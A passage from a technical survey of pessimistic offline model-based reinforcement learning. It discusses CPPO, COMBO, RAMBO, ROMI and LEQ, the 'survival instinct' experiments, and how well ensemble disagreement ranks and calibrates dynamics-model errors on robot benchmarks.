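The coefficient C†_π is the largest ratio, over all candidates, of a candidate's average squared error on the states and actions that π visits to its average squared error on the data. It is never larger than C_π and can be much smaller. For example, if the only unknown in the robot's dynamics is the friction of the floor, a candidate with the wrong friction also mispredicts slow walking, so a log of slow walking can cover a fast run that it does not contain. Less coverage is also enough when each part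 of the state depends on only a few other parts. Uehara and Sun show that the data then need to cover those small combinations separately, not every complete state.

Even with perfect coverage, the bound allows a loss of up to 41 out of 100 when both constants are 1, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05, and there are a million candidates and a million steps. If the coverage coefficient is above about 6, the bound exceeds 100 and guarantees nothing.

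CPPO is also hard to run. For each policy it considers, it must find the worst model among all those that fit the data, and with neural networks this set has no simple description. Uehara and Sun acknowledge that this maximin step is not computationally efficient. They propose sampling models from a Bayesian posterior instead, which replaces the worst-case guarantee with one that holds on average over the prior. RAMBO approximates the maximin problem by training the model adversarially.

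### Whether deep ensembles meet the assumptions

These theorems assume that the confidence sets are valid, the model class contains the true dynamics, and the data cover a good policy. Deep ensembles are not guaranteed to provide valid confidence sets, and on the standard benchmarks their model class does not, strictly speaking, contain the true dynamics.

A valid confidence set must contain the true dynamics with a stated probability. Ensemble disagreement does not guarantee this, because the members can all make the same error. Using the members themselves as the set K does not solve the problem, because K contains every candidate that fits the data about as well as the best one, while an ensemble contains only the five or seven networks that one training procedure happened to find. If all of them belong to K, the worst return among them is at least as high as the worst return over K. A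 policy that maximises the worst of five predictions is therefore less pessimistic than the theorem requires.

Uehara and Sun point out that earlier theory for pessimistic model-based methods often assumed that an uncertainty estimate was available for every state and action. They say this limits the theory to special cases such as Gaussian processes and models that are linear in known features. CPPO avoids this assumption but requires a search that nobody can carry out exactly with deep networks.

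Realizability, the condition that the model class contains the true dynamics, fails on D4RL's robot tasks because a Gaussian prediction cannot exactly match a deterministic simulator. A close approximation may be enough in practice. But Steier notes that existing offline guarantees assume exact realizability, and that theorists lack sharp results on how approximation error combines with limited data and poor coverage.

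Many guarantees for model-free methods also require Bellman completeness, which means that applying a Bellman update to any Q-function in the class gives another function in the class. Enlarging the class can break this condition. Uehara and Sun do not assume it, which is an advantage of learning a model. But realizability is usually a stronger assumption for a model than for a Q-function, because a model has to represent the whole dynamics.

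The ensemble does not affect whether the data cover a good policy. D4RL's medium-expert data plausibly cover one, because they include an expert's behaviour. Data from a random policy probably do not.

Even a valid Γ can be too large. In a toy comparison in *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, PEVI's results depended heavily on the constant that scales its penalty, which the experiment varied from 0 to 10. A larger penalty can change which arm the learner prefers. Suppose the bandit also has an arm C, with 100 tries and an average of 0.75. Its lower bound is 0.61, so the pessimistic learner prefers it to A. Doubling the width of every interval lowers the bounds to 0.48 for C and 0.51 for A, so the learner chooses A, which is probably the worse arm.

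### What minimax optimality does not settle

An algorithm is minimax-optimal if no other algorithm has a smaller loss in its worst environment, usually up to constants or similar factors. Jin and colleagues prove a result of this kind for PEVI in linear MDPs, where rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. The result supports the claim that PEVI uses its data efficiently, but worst-case loss alone is not a reason to prefer pessimism to other rules.

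Suppose every reward is 0 or 1 in the earlier bandit, with 1,000 tries of arm A and two of arm B. B's lower bound can then never exceed 0.04, so if A's true mean is 0.12 and B's is 1, the pessimist almost always picks A and loses 0.88. The greedy learner's average loss is at most about 0.15, whatever the two means are. It reaches that level, for example, when A's mean is just below 1 and B's is 2/3. B then gives a reward of 1 on both tries with probability 4/9, and when that happens the greedy learner wrongly picks B and loses about 1/3.

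The pessimist can do better than the greedy learner when many arms have been tried only a few times. Suppose A's true mean is 0.6, and the log also contains 1,000 arms that each have a true mean of 0.1 and were tried twice. At least one of them almost certainly gave a reward both times, so the greedy learner picks it and loses 0.5, while the pessimist picks A. But in the worst case over all possible means, both learners can still lose about 0.9 or more.

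Pessimism has an advantage when the dataset covers many policies poorly but covers a good one well. The first condition is easy to meet in offline learning because there are so many possible policies. The second is an assumption about the dataset, and when it fails, pessimism can be the worse choice.

### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) show the role of the dataset even more clearly in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents, many of them on data in which they had replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negatives of the true rewards. The table gives normalized scores for ATAC, a provably pessimistic model-free algorithm, and for behaviour cloning.

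| Dataset | Cloning | ATAC, true reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC scored higher when trained with any of the wrong rewards than with the true reward. With zero reward everywhere, its policy kept the hopper upright for an average of 999.7 steps out of 1,000, compared with 808 under the true reward.

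Li and colleagues attribute this to a "survival instinct". A pessimistic learner assigns low value to leaving the data, so it favors policies that can stay within the data for a long time, whatever the rewards are. For example, if every reward in the data is zero and the HALT state in MOReL's pessimistic MDP gives a reward of −1 per step, a policy that never enters the unknown region is optimal.

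Staying within the data leads to good behaviour only if the data have a suitable bias. Hopper's attempts end when it falls, and in the medium data the longer attempts have higher scores. The robot has to keep hopping to stay within such data for 1,000 steps. HalfCheetah's attempts all last 1,000 steps, so surviving does not require running well, and the wrong rewards gave results close to cloning or worse. The more varied medium-replay data contain more ways to survive, which probably explains why the true reward mattered more with those data.

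The formal result has three conditions. The data must cover the optimal policy, the algorithm must be sufficiently pessimistic, and any policy that stays within the data and does well on the wrong reward must also do well on the true one. If all three hold, the learned policy is close to optimal and rarely leaves the data. The proof does not account for the difficulty of finding such a policy.

Two details of the experiments make the results less surprising. Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and each kind of reward, and chose the best by normalized score, which depends on the true reward. When they used wrong rewards, they also removed the steps on which Hopper and Walker2d fall, because otherwise a robot could stay within the data by falling. On the random Hopper data, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward and 22.6 with zero reward. With the true reward and the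 falls removed, it scored 18.8, so most of the apparent benefit of the wrong reward came from removing the falls.

The effect also varied between algorithms. On the medium Walker2d data, CQL's score fell from 81.4 with the true rewards to 2.0 when all rewards were set to zero. In 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, ATAC and a similar method generally matched or beat cloning despite the wrong rewards. On the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with negated rewards and 82% with the true ones, compared with 58% for cloning. But the researchers had changed these tasks to end on success, and without that change the data would generally lack the helpful bias.

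Li and colleagues prove that MOPO, MOReL and CPPO have the same survival instinct if their pessimism is strong enough, but they did not test any model-based method in experiments. If the effect also occurs in practice, a high score on Hopper or Walker2d is weak evidence that a method's value estimates are sound. The effect might also contribute to MOReL's lead over MOPO on those two robots. Li and colleagues recommend training each algorithm on wrong rewards as a control, to show how much of its score comes from the data alone.

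The theory also predicts safe behaviour if the data contain only safe states and some safe policy can stay within them. To test this, Li and colleagues removed every step that incurred a safety cost from 16 SafetyGymnasium datasets and ran ATAC on the rest. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised safe-learning algorithm for each task did so on seven. But on two tasks where a simulated car drives in a circle, ATAC's safety cost was more than five times the limit. Removing unsafe steps from a dataset does not ensure that the remaining data support a safe policy, or that the algorithm will find one.

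## Pessimism without uncertainty estimates

MOPO and MOReL both need an estimate of the model's error for every state and action, and deep ensembles do not guarantee a valid one. Several later methods avoid this estimate by building pessimism into the critic's loss, the training of the dynamics model, or the way the critic averages its targets.

### The case against uncertainty estimates

In *COMBO*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested how well MOPO's penalty, the largest variance that any ensemble member predicts, tracks the model's true error on the jumping and angled-run tasks from the MOPO paper. They fitted a line relating the two and found that the penalty predicted the error poorly on both tasks. They suggest that this may be the main reason uncertainty-based methods do badly when a task takes the agent far from the data.

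Park and Lee (2024) object in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* that a policy trained with a penalty no longer maximises the true value. They consider this especially harmful when rewards are rare and distant, because neighbouring states then have similar values and a small error in the penalty can reverse their ranking.

The COMBO test covers only predicted variance, not the ensemble disagreement that MOReL uses, so it provides little evidence about MOReL. In the MOPO paper's ablation, using the true prediction error as the penalty did not raise the return on the jumping task, so poor uncertainty estimates probably weren't what limited MOPO's return there.

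### COMBO: lowering values on imagined data

COMBO (conservative offline model-based policy optimization) keeps most of MOPO's algorithm but replaces the reward penalty with an extra term in the critic's loss. Let ρ(s,a) be a pair's share of the data, as in the coverage coefficient, and let d̂_π(s,a) be its share of the policy's rollouts in the model. (The paper uses ρ for the rollouts instead.) Each round of training finds the Q that minimises

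β · ( E_{d̂_π}[Q(s,a)] − E_ρ[Q(s,a)] ) + ½ · E_m[ (Q(s,a) − y)² ],

where y is the usual target, r + γQ(s′,a′), computed from the previous round's Q.

The first expectation lowers Q on imagined pairs, the second raises it on real ones, and β sets the strength of both. The last term is an ordinary Bellman update on a mixture of data, m = fρ + (1 − f)d̂_π, in which a fraction f is real. If the critic can set each value separately, as in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

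Q(s,a) = y − β · (d̂_π(s,a) − ρ(s,a)) / m(s,a).

COMBO therefore does apply a penalty, but it depends on how often a pair appears rather than on the model's error. With f = 0.5, a pair that the policy visits in the model but that is missing from the log loses 2β. A pair equally common in both loses nothing, and a logged pair that the policy never visits gains 2β. If the log has no example of the robot leaning forward by forty degrees, the penalty for leaning that far is 2β per step, whether or not the model predicts the outcome correctly. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a policy that stayed outside the data forever would lose 100 in discounted return.

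COMBO builds on CQL, a model-free method that lowers the values of unfamiliar actions in logged states. COMBO mostly lowers values in states generated by its learned model, and Yu and colleagues give a condition under which COMBO's average value estimate on the data is higher than CQL's.

### COMBO's guarantee of safe improvement

For a large enough β, the estimated value averaged over starting states is at most the true value. Individual states can still have values that are too high. The guarantee of safe improvement says that, with high probability, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

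J(π̂, M) ≥ J(π_D, M) − ζ,

where π_D is the policy that collected the data. Up to constants,

ζ = γf/(1 − γ)² · (sampling error) + γ(1 − f)/(1 − γ)² · (model error) − βC/(1 − γ).

The sampling error grows with the number of actions and the distance between the two policies, and shrinks as each state appears more often in the data. The model error is the total variation distance between the learned dynamics and the dynamics given by raw counts in the data. A larger f puts more weight on the data and less on the model.

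The last term requires π̂ to have an average penalty at least C higher than π_D's, for some positive C. Yu and colleagues consider this reasonable because π_D's own rollouts should resemble the data. But for any fixed C, the condition must fail once β is large enough, because returns are bounded and βC would imply an impossible improvement.

The proof also assumes that values are stored in a table and that estimated Bellman updates are close to their true averages. A robot with continuous torques has infinitely many actions and rarely visits the same state twice, so the sampling term is infinite. "Safe" here means only that the new policy is not much worse than the one that collected the data. If the robot often fell under the old policy, it can also fall under the new one without violating the guarantee.

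The experiments support COMBO more strongly than the theorem does. On the jumping task, COMBO returned 5,309, MOPO 4,017 and MOReL 3,229. The gap was small on the angled run, where COMBO returned 2,777, MOPO 2,531 and MOReL 2,660. In a third task, where a robot arm had to close a door using logged data from policies that had learned to open it, COMBO succeeded 98.3% of the time, MOPO 65.8% and MOReL 42.9%. COMBO chose β and f by picking the setting with the smallest gap between imagined and real Q-values, without testing policies in the simulator.

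### RAMBO: a model trained against the policy

RAMBO (robust adversarial model-based offline RL), which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, introduced, makes the dynamics model itself pessimistic. It is a practical approximation to CPPO, the theoretical algorithm of Uehara and Sun, and addresses the same maximin problem, max over π of min over T′ in K of J(π, T′), where

K = { T′ : E_D[ TV(T̂(·|s,a), T′(·|s,a))² ] ≤ ξ }.

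T̂ is the model that best fits the data, TV is total variation distance, and the average is over logged states and actions. Any T′ in K must stay close to T̂ where there are data but can predict anything elsewhere. MOPO and MOReL keep the learned dynamics unchanged wherever the policy is allowed to go, while RAMBO changes the model's predictions.

Finding the worst model in K is intractable, so RAMBO adjusts the model's weights φ by gradient descent on

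λ · J(π, T̂_φ) − E_D[ log T̂_φ(s′,r|s,a) ].

The first term lowers the policy's return in the model, and the second fits the model to the logged data. Here λ weights the first, adversarial term, not a reward penalty. An exact treatment would adjust λ until the model met the limit ξ, but Rigter and colleagues choose a fixed λ by hand and replace the total variation distance with the ordinary fitting loss.

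The gradient of the first term is

∇_φ J = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)) · ∇_φ log T̂_φ(s′,r|s,a) ],

averaged over the policy's rollouts in the model, with later steps counting for less. Suppose the model gives the leaning robot a 90% chance of staying upright, worth 90 including the reward, and a 10% chance of falling, worth 10. Q is then 82, and the bracket is +8 for staying upright and −72 for falling. Descending this gradient makes falling more likely. If the log contains many leaning steps after which the robot stayed upright, the fitting term resists the change. If it contains none, little does.

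RAMBO trains in two phases. It first fits seven networks to the data in the ordinary way and keeps the five with the lowest validation error. For the walking and running robots, it also initialises the policy with behaviour cloning. The second phase runs for 2,000 rounds. Each round includes 1,000 SAC updates, which raise the policy's value on a mixture of real steps and short rollouts, and 1,000 model updates, which lower that value.

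A one-dimensional example in the RAMBO paper shows the intended effect. The logged actions lie between −0.3 and 0.3, and higher actions in that range lead to better states. MBPO extrapolates the trend and picks an action near 1. After 15 rounds, RAMBO's model still fits the logged actions but predicts poor outcomes for actions outside that range, and the policy picks 0.3.

### How much the adversary contributes

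Without adversarial updates, RAMBO's average score over the twelve D4RL robot datasets fell from 68.9 to 57.9. On the medium Hopper data with five-step rollouts, RAMBO scored 92.8 with the updates and 47.5 without them, but the two scores differed by at most five points on all four HalfCheetah datasets. Rigter and colleagues tried three settings per dataset, and the one with λ = 0 gave the best result on four of the twelve.

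"RAMBO-RL: Robust Adversarial Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning" also compares RAMBO with COMBO on the Single Transition example. The agent takes one action between −1 and 1, and the state it reaches is a number that serves as its reward. The dataset covers four narrow bands of actions with average rewards of 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5, and every action well outside the bands gives 0.5. Over 20 runs, the average reward was 1.49 for RAMBO (standard deviation 0.05) and 1.41 for COMBO (standard deviation 0.12). If every run ended in one of the two best bands, these averages would imply that about seven COMBO runs and one RAMBO run ended in the 1.25 band.

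COMBO lowers values between the bands from the start, so each band becomes a separate peak, and a policy that climbs the nearest one can get stuck there. RAMBO's values between the bands start too high and fall only as the model changes, so the policy has time to move across. Rigter and colleagues suggest that other algorithms could also introduce pessimism gradually. But this example is a single-step problem, and it used a λ of 0.03, a hundred times the value they used on D4RL.

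*Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* examines why RAMBO needs such a small adversarial weight λ. On the medium-expert HalfCheetah data, Q-values were similar with λ at 0, 0.0003 or 0.005. At 0.05 they fell to extreme negative values, and at 0.1 the gradient exploded and training collapsed. The adversary pushes the model toward places where value drops sharply, and the fitting term hardly limits this shift outside the data.

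The paper's alternative, ROMI, trains the model to predict a next state whose value is close to the lowest value of any state within a distance ξ of the recorded next state. If all the states within that distance have values of about 80, the predicted state's value should stay near 80, but if one of them is a fall with a value of 10, it should drop to about 10. The paper reports that ROMI significantly outperforms RAMBO on D4RL and NeoRL.

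ROMI's rule can miss the worst case over all dynamics within a Wasserstein distance ξ of the fitted model, although the paper presents the rule as exact. That distance limits only how far probability moves on average. With ξ = 1 and a fall ten units away, for example, an adversary could move 10% of the probability to the fall and lower the value from 80 to 73, while ROMI's rule would not reach the fall. ROMI also applies the rule only at logged steps, so pessimism elsewhere depends on how the network generalises.

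### Lower-expectile Q-learning

LEQ, the method that Park and Lee propose, leaves the model alone and makes the critic's averaging pessimistic. A critic trained with squared error learns the mean of its targets. LEQ weights the squared error by 1 − τ when the estimate is above the target and by τ when it is below, with τ under 0.5. The result is a lower expectile. With τ = 0.1, overestimates cost nine times as much as underestimates. For targets of 80, 80, 80, 80 and 10, the mean is 66 and the expectile is

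(4 × 80 + 9 × 10) / 13 ≈ 31.5.

The targets come from ten-step rollouts in which a randomly chosen ensemble member predicts each step. LEQ averages the returns estimated after one step, two steps and so on. These averages are called λ-returns, but this λ is unrelated to any penalty. Longer returns rely more on predicted rewards and less on the critic's estimates. The policy also maximises the lower expectile. On real steps, the critic trains with ordinary squared error.

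Park and Lee tested LEQ on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot is rewarded only when it reaches a distant goal. Earlier model-based methods had mostly failed on these tasks, and MOBILE never succeeded in any of the mazes. The table gives success rates in percent and includes IQL-TD-MPC, another model-based method, and TAP, which plans with a sequence-prediction model.

| Maze and dataset | COMBO | RAMBO | IQL-TD-MPC | TAP | LEQ |
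|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 80.3 | 25.0 | 52.0 | 81.5 | 94.4 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 57.3 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 68.5 | 71.0 |
| Medium, play | 0.0 | 16.4 | 88.8 | 78.0 | 58.8 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.0 | 23.2 | 40.3 | 85.0 | 46.2 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 82.0 | 60.2 |
| Ultra, play | – | – | 20.6 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| Ultra, diverse | – | – | 3.6 | 26.0 | 55.8 |

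In the ablations, much of LEQ's success came from changes other than the expectile. MOBILE with LEQ's network settings scored a total of 14 over the eight datasets. Reducing the weight of imagined data in the critic's loss from 95% to 25% raised the total to 213, and a longer horizon with less discounting raised it to 285. When Park and Lee replaced LEQ's expectile with MOBILE's uncertainty penalty, the total was 339, compared with 462 for LEQ in the same experiment. The penalty did worse than the expectile, but it can clearly work on AntMaze too.

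Extending LEQ's rollouts from ten steps to fifteen reduced its success in both ultra mazes to zero. LEQ was also given the true rule for when an attempt ends, and its total fell to 233 when it used a learned rule instead.

In the medium mazes, LEQ's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 on the "play" data. Park and Lee found places where two corridors run close together and every learned model predicts that the robot can walk through the wall between them. An expectile cannot correct this error, because if all the sampled outcomes are wrong in the same way, the lowest of them is wrong too.

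### Different sets of plausible models

In a robust MDP, the agent knows only a set of possible environments and maximises its return in the worst one. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes pessimistic offline methods, including model-free ones, as ways of solving a robust MDP that differ only in the set K of possible environments and the degree of robustness. Strict robustness uses the worst model in K. Soft robustness lets the adversary choose more extreme models but penalises it for doing so. The table shows what each method's adversary can change.

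| Method | What can change | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | The reward of any pair | At most λu(s,a) |
| MOReL | The next state after an unknown pair | None, and HALT is allowed |
| CPPO | Dynamics and rewards everywhere | Average squared distance from T̂ on the data of at most ξ |
| RAMBO | The same as CPPO | A cost for fitting the data less well |
| COMBO | The reward of any pair | A cost set by β and the data |
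| LEQ | The probabilities of sampled outcomes | No outcome's weight grows more than (1 − τ)/τ times as much as another's |
| ROMI | The next state after a logged pair | At most ξ from the recorded state |

The correspondence is exact for MOPO and MOReL. For every policy, the worst rewards in MOPO's set are r − λu, which gives MOPO's penalised MDP. If no reward is below −κ, the worst next state in MOReL's set is always HALT, which gives MOReL's pessimistic MDP.

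COMBO's case takes one more step. If real and imagined steps follow the same dynamics, its penalties lower the policy's return by a total of

βf/(1 − γ) · Σ (d̂_π(s,a) − ρ(s,a))² / m(s,a).

This is a distance between the pairs the policy visits and the pairs in the data. It is convex in d̂_π, so subtracting it is equivalent to letting an adversary change the rewards subject to a penalty. LEQ's row is exact for a single step. In the example with τ = 0.1, the worst allowed weighting counts the outcome of 10 nine times as heavily as each 80, which gives 31.5 again. With longer returns, LEQ reweights whole rollouts.

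Choosing a set of plausible models means making a judgment about epistemic uncertainty. These methods don't calculate an error estimate u(s,a), but a designer still has to decide how far the real environment might be from the learned model by setting β, λ, τ or ξ. Most of these methods also still use ensembles. COMBO and RAMBO generate rollouts with an ensemble, and in LEQ, disagreement between the members spreads out the targets, which lowers the expectile. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025), which trains the agent against a second policy with the opposite reward, also starts by training an ensemble.

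LEQ also has difficulty separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the data cover an action thoroughly, and the action earns 100 or 0 with equal probability. Its true value is 50, but LEQ's target on imagined data with τ = 0.1 is 10, even if the model is perfect.

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, points out that the robust approach ignores how likely each model is, so it may give up performance in nearly every plausible environment to do better in a very unlikely one.

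A suitable set of models is also not enough if the algorithm cannot find the worst one. No logged step in AntMaze passes through a wall, so RAMBO's set K includes models in which the wall stops the robot. Yet RAMBO reached the goal in at most 23% of attempts in the medium mazes, and it did best there with λ = 0, which turns the adversary off.

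## How well ensemble disagreement predicts model error

Yu and colleagues dropped uncertainty estimates from COMBO partly because MOPO's penalty predicted the model's true error poorly on two tasks. Later experiments, which compared more uncertainty measures on more data, suggest that ensembles rank predictions by error fairly well but are much less reliable for estimating the size of each error.

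### What a penalty has to predict

An uncertainty estimate can be useful in several ways. It can rank errors, so that worse predictions get larger values. It can match the size of the errors, which is called calibration. It can detect the few predictions that are badly wrong. It can also bound every error, so that no error is larger than its estimate, which is the most demanding of these properties.

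MOPO's proof requires the penalty to be at least as large as the model's inflation of the estimated return. This only has to hold on average along a rollout, but it must hold for every policy, including one that heads straight for an underestimated error. An estimate can rank errors perfectly and still fail this requirement. Suppose a model makes five predictions of the robot's lean, each degree of error raises the policy's estimated return by one point, and the penalty coefficient λ is 2.

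| Prediction | True error (degrees) | Estimated error | Inflation left after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| D | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| E | 40 | 0.9 | 38.2 |

The estimates are in the same order as the errors, so their rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is 1. The ordinary correlation, which measures how linear the relationship is, is also high, at 0.81. But the estimate for E is 44 times too small, and a policy that maximises penalised return still chooses E. Raising λ to 45 would make the penalty at least as large as the error in all five cases, although A would then lose 22.5 points for an error worth 1.

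Testing cannot establish a bound either. If the estimate exceeded the error on all of 10,000 held-out steps, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of steps from the same distribution. That conclusion does not carry over to the optimised policy, because policy optimisation changes the distribution.

### Six measures and two tests

Lu, Ball and colleagues made the most detailed comparison in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They computed six uncertainty measures from the same kind of ensemble. In the formulas, member b of an ensemble of B models predicts a Gaussian T̂_b with mean μ_b and covariance matrix Σ_b, and σ_b² is the predicted variance of each state component.

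| Measure | Formula | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | max_b ‖Σ_b‖ | MOPO |
| Largest pairwise difference | max_{b,c} ‖μ_b − μ_c‖ | MOReL |
| Ensemble variance | (1/B) Σ (σ_b² + μ_b²) − μ̄² | Deep ensembles in general |
| Ensemble standard deviation | Square root of the ensemble variance | Deep ensembles in general |
| Log-likelihood variance | Variance over b of log T̂_b(s′) | LOMPO, a method for images |
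| Leave-one-out divergence | KL(T̂_b ‖ T̂_{−b}) | M2AC |

The ensemble variance is the total variance from the earlier split, so it adds disagreement to the average predicted variance. Only the pairwise difference measures disagreement alone. For the log-likelihood variance, s′ is a next state drawn from one member. The leave-one-out measure compares a random member with a single Gaussian that summarises the rest, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

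In the transfer test, Lu and colleagues trained ensembles on one D4RL dataset and tested them on the same robot's other datasets, which different policies had collected. They compared each measure with the squared error of the predicted next state.

The other test used the kind of data that model exploitation produces. They trained policies in the model without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and used them to generate rollouts. They then set the real simulator to each imagined state, took the same action, and compared the simulator's next state with the model's. The table gives rank correlations with the true error, averaged over datasets.

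| Measure | HalfCheetah, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitative | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
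| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

If penalty and error were jointly normal, a rank correlation of 0.82 would mean that, of two randomly chosen predictions, the one with the larger penalty has the larger error 81% of the time. At a correlation of 0.61 this falls to 72%, compared with 50% by chance. On HalfCheetah, the penalty therefore ranks errors noticeably less well on exploitative rollouts, which matter most for offline learning. Hopper, the only other robot tested, shows no such drop.

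MOPO's penalty did better here than in the COMBO test. One reason may be that COMBO's test fitted a straight line, which is stricter than comparing ranks. In this experiment too, linear correlations were lower than rank correlations, between 0.41 and 0.55 for MOPO's penalty and between 0.52 and 0.64 for the ensemble standard deviation. The tasks also differed, since COMBO's required behaviour that the data did not contain.

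The two measures based on probability densities did far worse than the others. Lu and colleagues point out that such statistics are very sensitive. For example, if two members' means differ by 0.1, the squared term in the log-likelihood, (μ − s′)²/σ², is 1 when σ is 0.1 and 100 when σ is 0.01, so the measure can be largest where the networks are most confident.

Neither kind of correlation depends on the scale of the penalty. If every estimate were a hundred times too small, all the figures in the table would stay the same, so they provide no evidence about calibration.

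### Catching the large errors

Lu and colleagues found that, across 30,000 rollouts, the median model error generally rose with the number of steps. In individual rollouts, however, the error came in spikes, and the model often returned to accurate predictions afterwards.

Even after the model becomes accurate again, the policy still collects all the later rewards from a state that the real robot would not have reached, so a penalty must catch the spikes in error.

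Lu and colleagues therefore tested how well each measure detected large errors, again on the exploitative rollouts. The ensemble standard deviation was among the best measures.

| Errors counted as large | AUC | Average precision | Average precision of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Largest 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Largest 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen step with a large error has a higher penalty than a randomly chosen step with a smaller error. Precision is the share of flagged steps whose errors are large. Average precision combines the precision at all thresholds, from strict ones that flag a few steps to loose ones that catch every large error.

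An AUC of 0.90 sounds better than it is, because large errors are rare and false alarms come from a much bigger group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 predicted steps have large errors, and the penalties of the two groups follow overlapping normal curves that give an AUC of 0.90. (The average precision is then about 0.60, slightly better than the measured value.)

| Large errors caught, out of 100 | Accurate steps flagged, out of 900 | Large errors missed |
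|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 31 | 50 |
| 80 | about 149 | 20 |
| 90 | about 268 | 10 |

With 20 misses in 1,000 steps, a rollout of ten randomly chosen steps would contain an undetected large error 18% of the time. But a policy does not choose its steps at random. If one of those 20 errors leads to a high-value state, policy optimisation changes the policy to trigger that error as often as possible, and the other 980 steps have little effect on the result. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also takes accurate data away from the policy, as in MOReL's experiments with strict thresholds.

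The experiment may overstate how well the penalties track model error. Its exploitative policies were trained without a penalty, so their training did not favour errors that a penalty would miss. A policy trained with the penalty gains most from errors where the penalty is low, so on its own rollouts the correlation between penalty and error could be lower than in either test.

### Model error and distance from the data

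A dynamics model's error does not always increase with distance from the training data. In a single Hopper rollout, Lu and colleagues found one stretch where the model predicted the dynamics incorrectly even though the states and actions closely resembled the training data, and another where it predicted accurately although the data contained nothing similar.

To see whether the measures detect model error or distance from the dataset, they repeated the detection test using the distance from an imagined state-action pair to its nearest neighbour in the dataset as the label. For the most distant 10% of pairs, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUC of 0.79 and an average precision of 0.38, compared with 0.90 and 0.55 for the largest errors. The gap was smaller for the most extreme 1%, with an AUC of 0.90 for distance and 0.93 for error.

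A possible reason is feature collapse, in which a network maps very different inputs to almost the same internal representation. If every member represents a robot's lean of forty degrees much like a lean of ten, they will all make similar predictions for both and hardly disagree. This is harmless if the robot responds similarly at both angles, but if it falls at forty degrees, the members agree on a wrong prediction.

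Lu and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may succeed because they can use imagined data that are unfamiliar but accurate. COMBO's penalty would tend to lower the value of such data. But low disagreement far from the data can also result from feature collapse, and an offline agent has no simulator to check whether the model's predictions there are accurate.

### The number of ensemble members

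Adding ensemble members does not reliably improve how well disagreement ranks predictions by error. In Lu and colleagues' tests, the best number of members depended on the robot, the dataset and the measure, and adding more sometimes raised the rank correlation but lowered the Pearson correlation.

The number of members also changes the scale of some measures. If the members' predictions of one quantity are independent Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of 1, the largest pairwise difference averages 2.06 for four members, 2.70 for seven and 3.47 for fifteen. A threshold or penalty weight that suits four members would therefore be too strict for fifteen, even though the uncertainty is the same. The ensemble standard deviation and variance changed least with the number of members, so thresholds and weights based on them need less retuning. MOPO draws next states from its five best networks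 but computes the penalty from all seven.

### Correct ranking with the wrong scale

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested calibration directly on RWM-U, a published model of a four-legged robot. RWM-U has five ensemble members, and its offline policy training penalizes the standard deviation of their mean predictions. In 100-step rollouts, the length the method uses, this disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the true error. It also ranked errors better than the number of steps into the rollout did, which is a useful check because error tends to grow with time anyway.

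Ensemble disagreement greatly underestimated the size of the errors. Only 4.6% of the errors were within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. If the errors were Gaussian, their standard deviation would be about 17 times what the disagreement implied.

Some of this gap was present at the first step. The members share most of their network, so their disagreement cannot reflect errors in the shared part. The published code also feeds the ensemble's average prediction back to every member at each step, which stops their rollouts from drifting apart. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, as in the TS∞ scheme, coverage rose to 33%. If the errors were Gaussian, that coverage would mean they were still more than twice as large as the disagreement implied.

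A larger λ can correct a constant factor, but here the factor changed along the rollout. Singh also fitted a separate correction for each rollout length on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. For the published model, this restored normal coverage at one standard deviation but not at two, so the remaining miscalibration was in the tails, where a policy can gain most from an undetected error.

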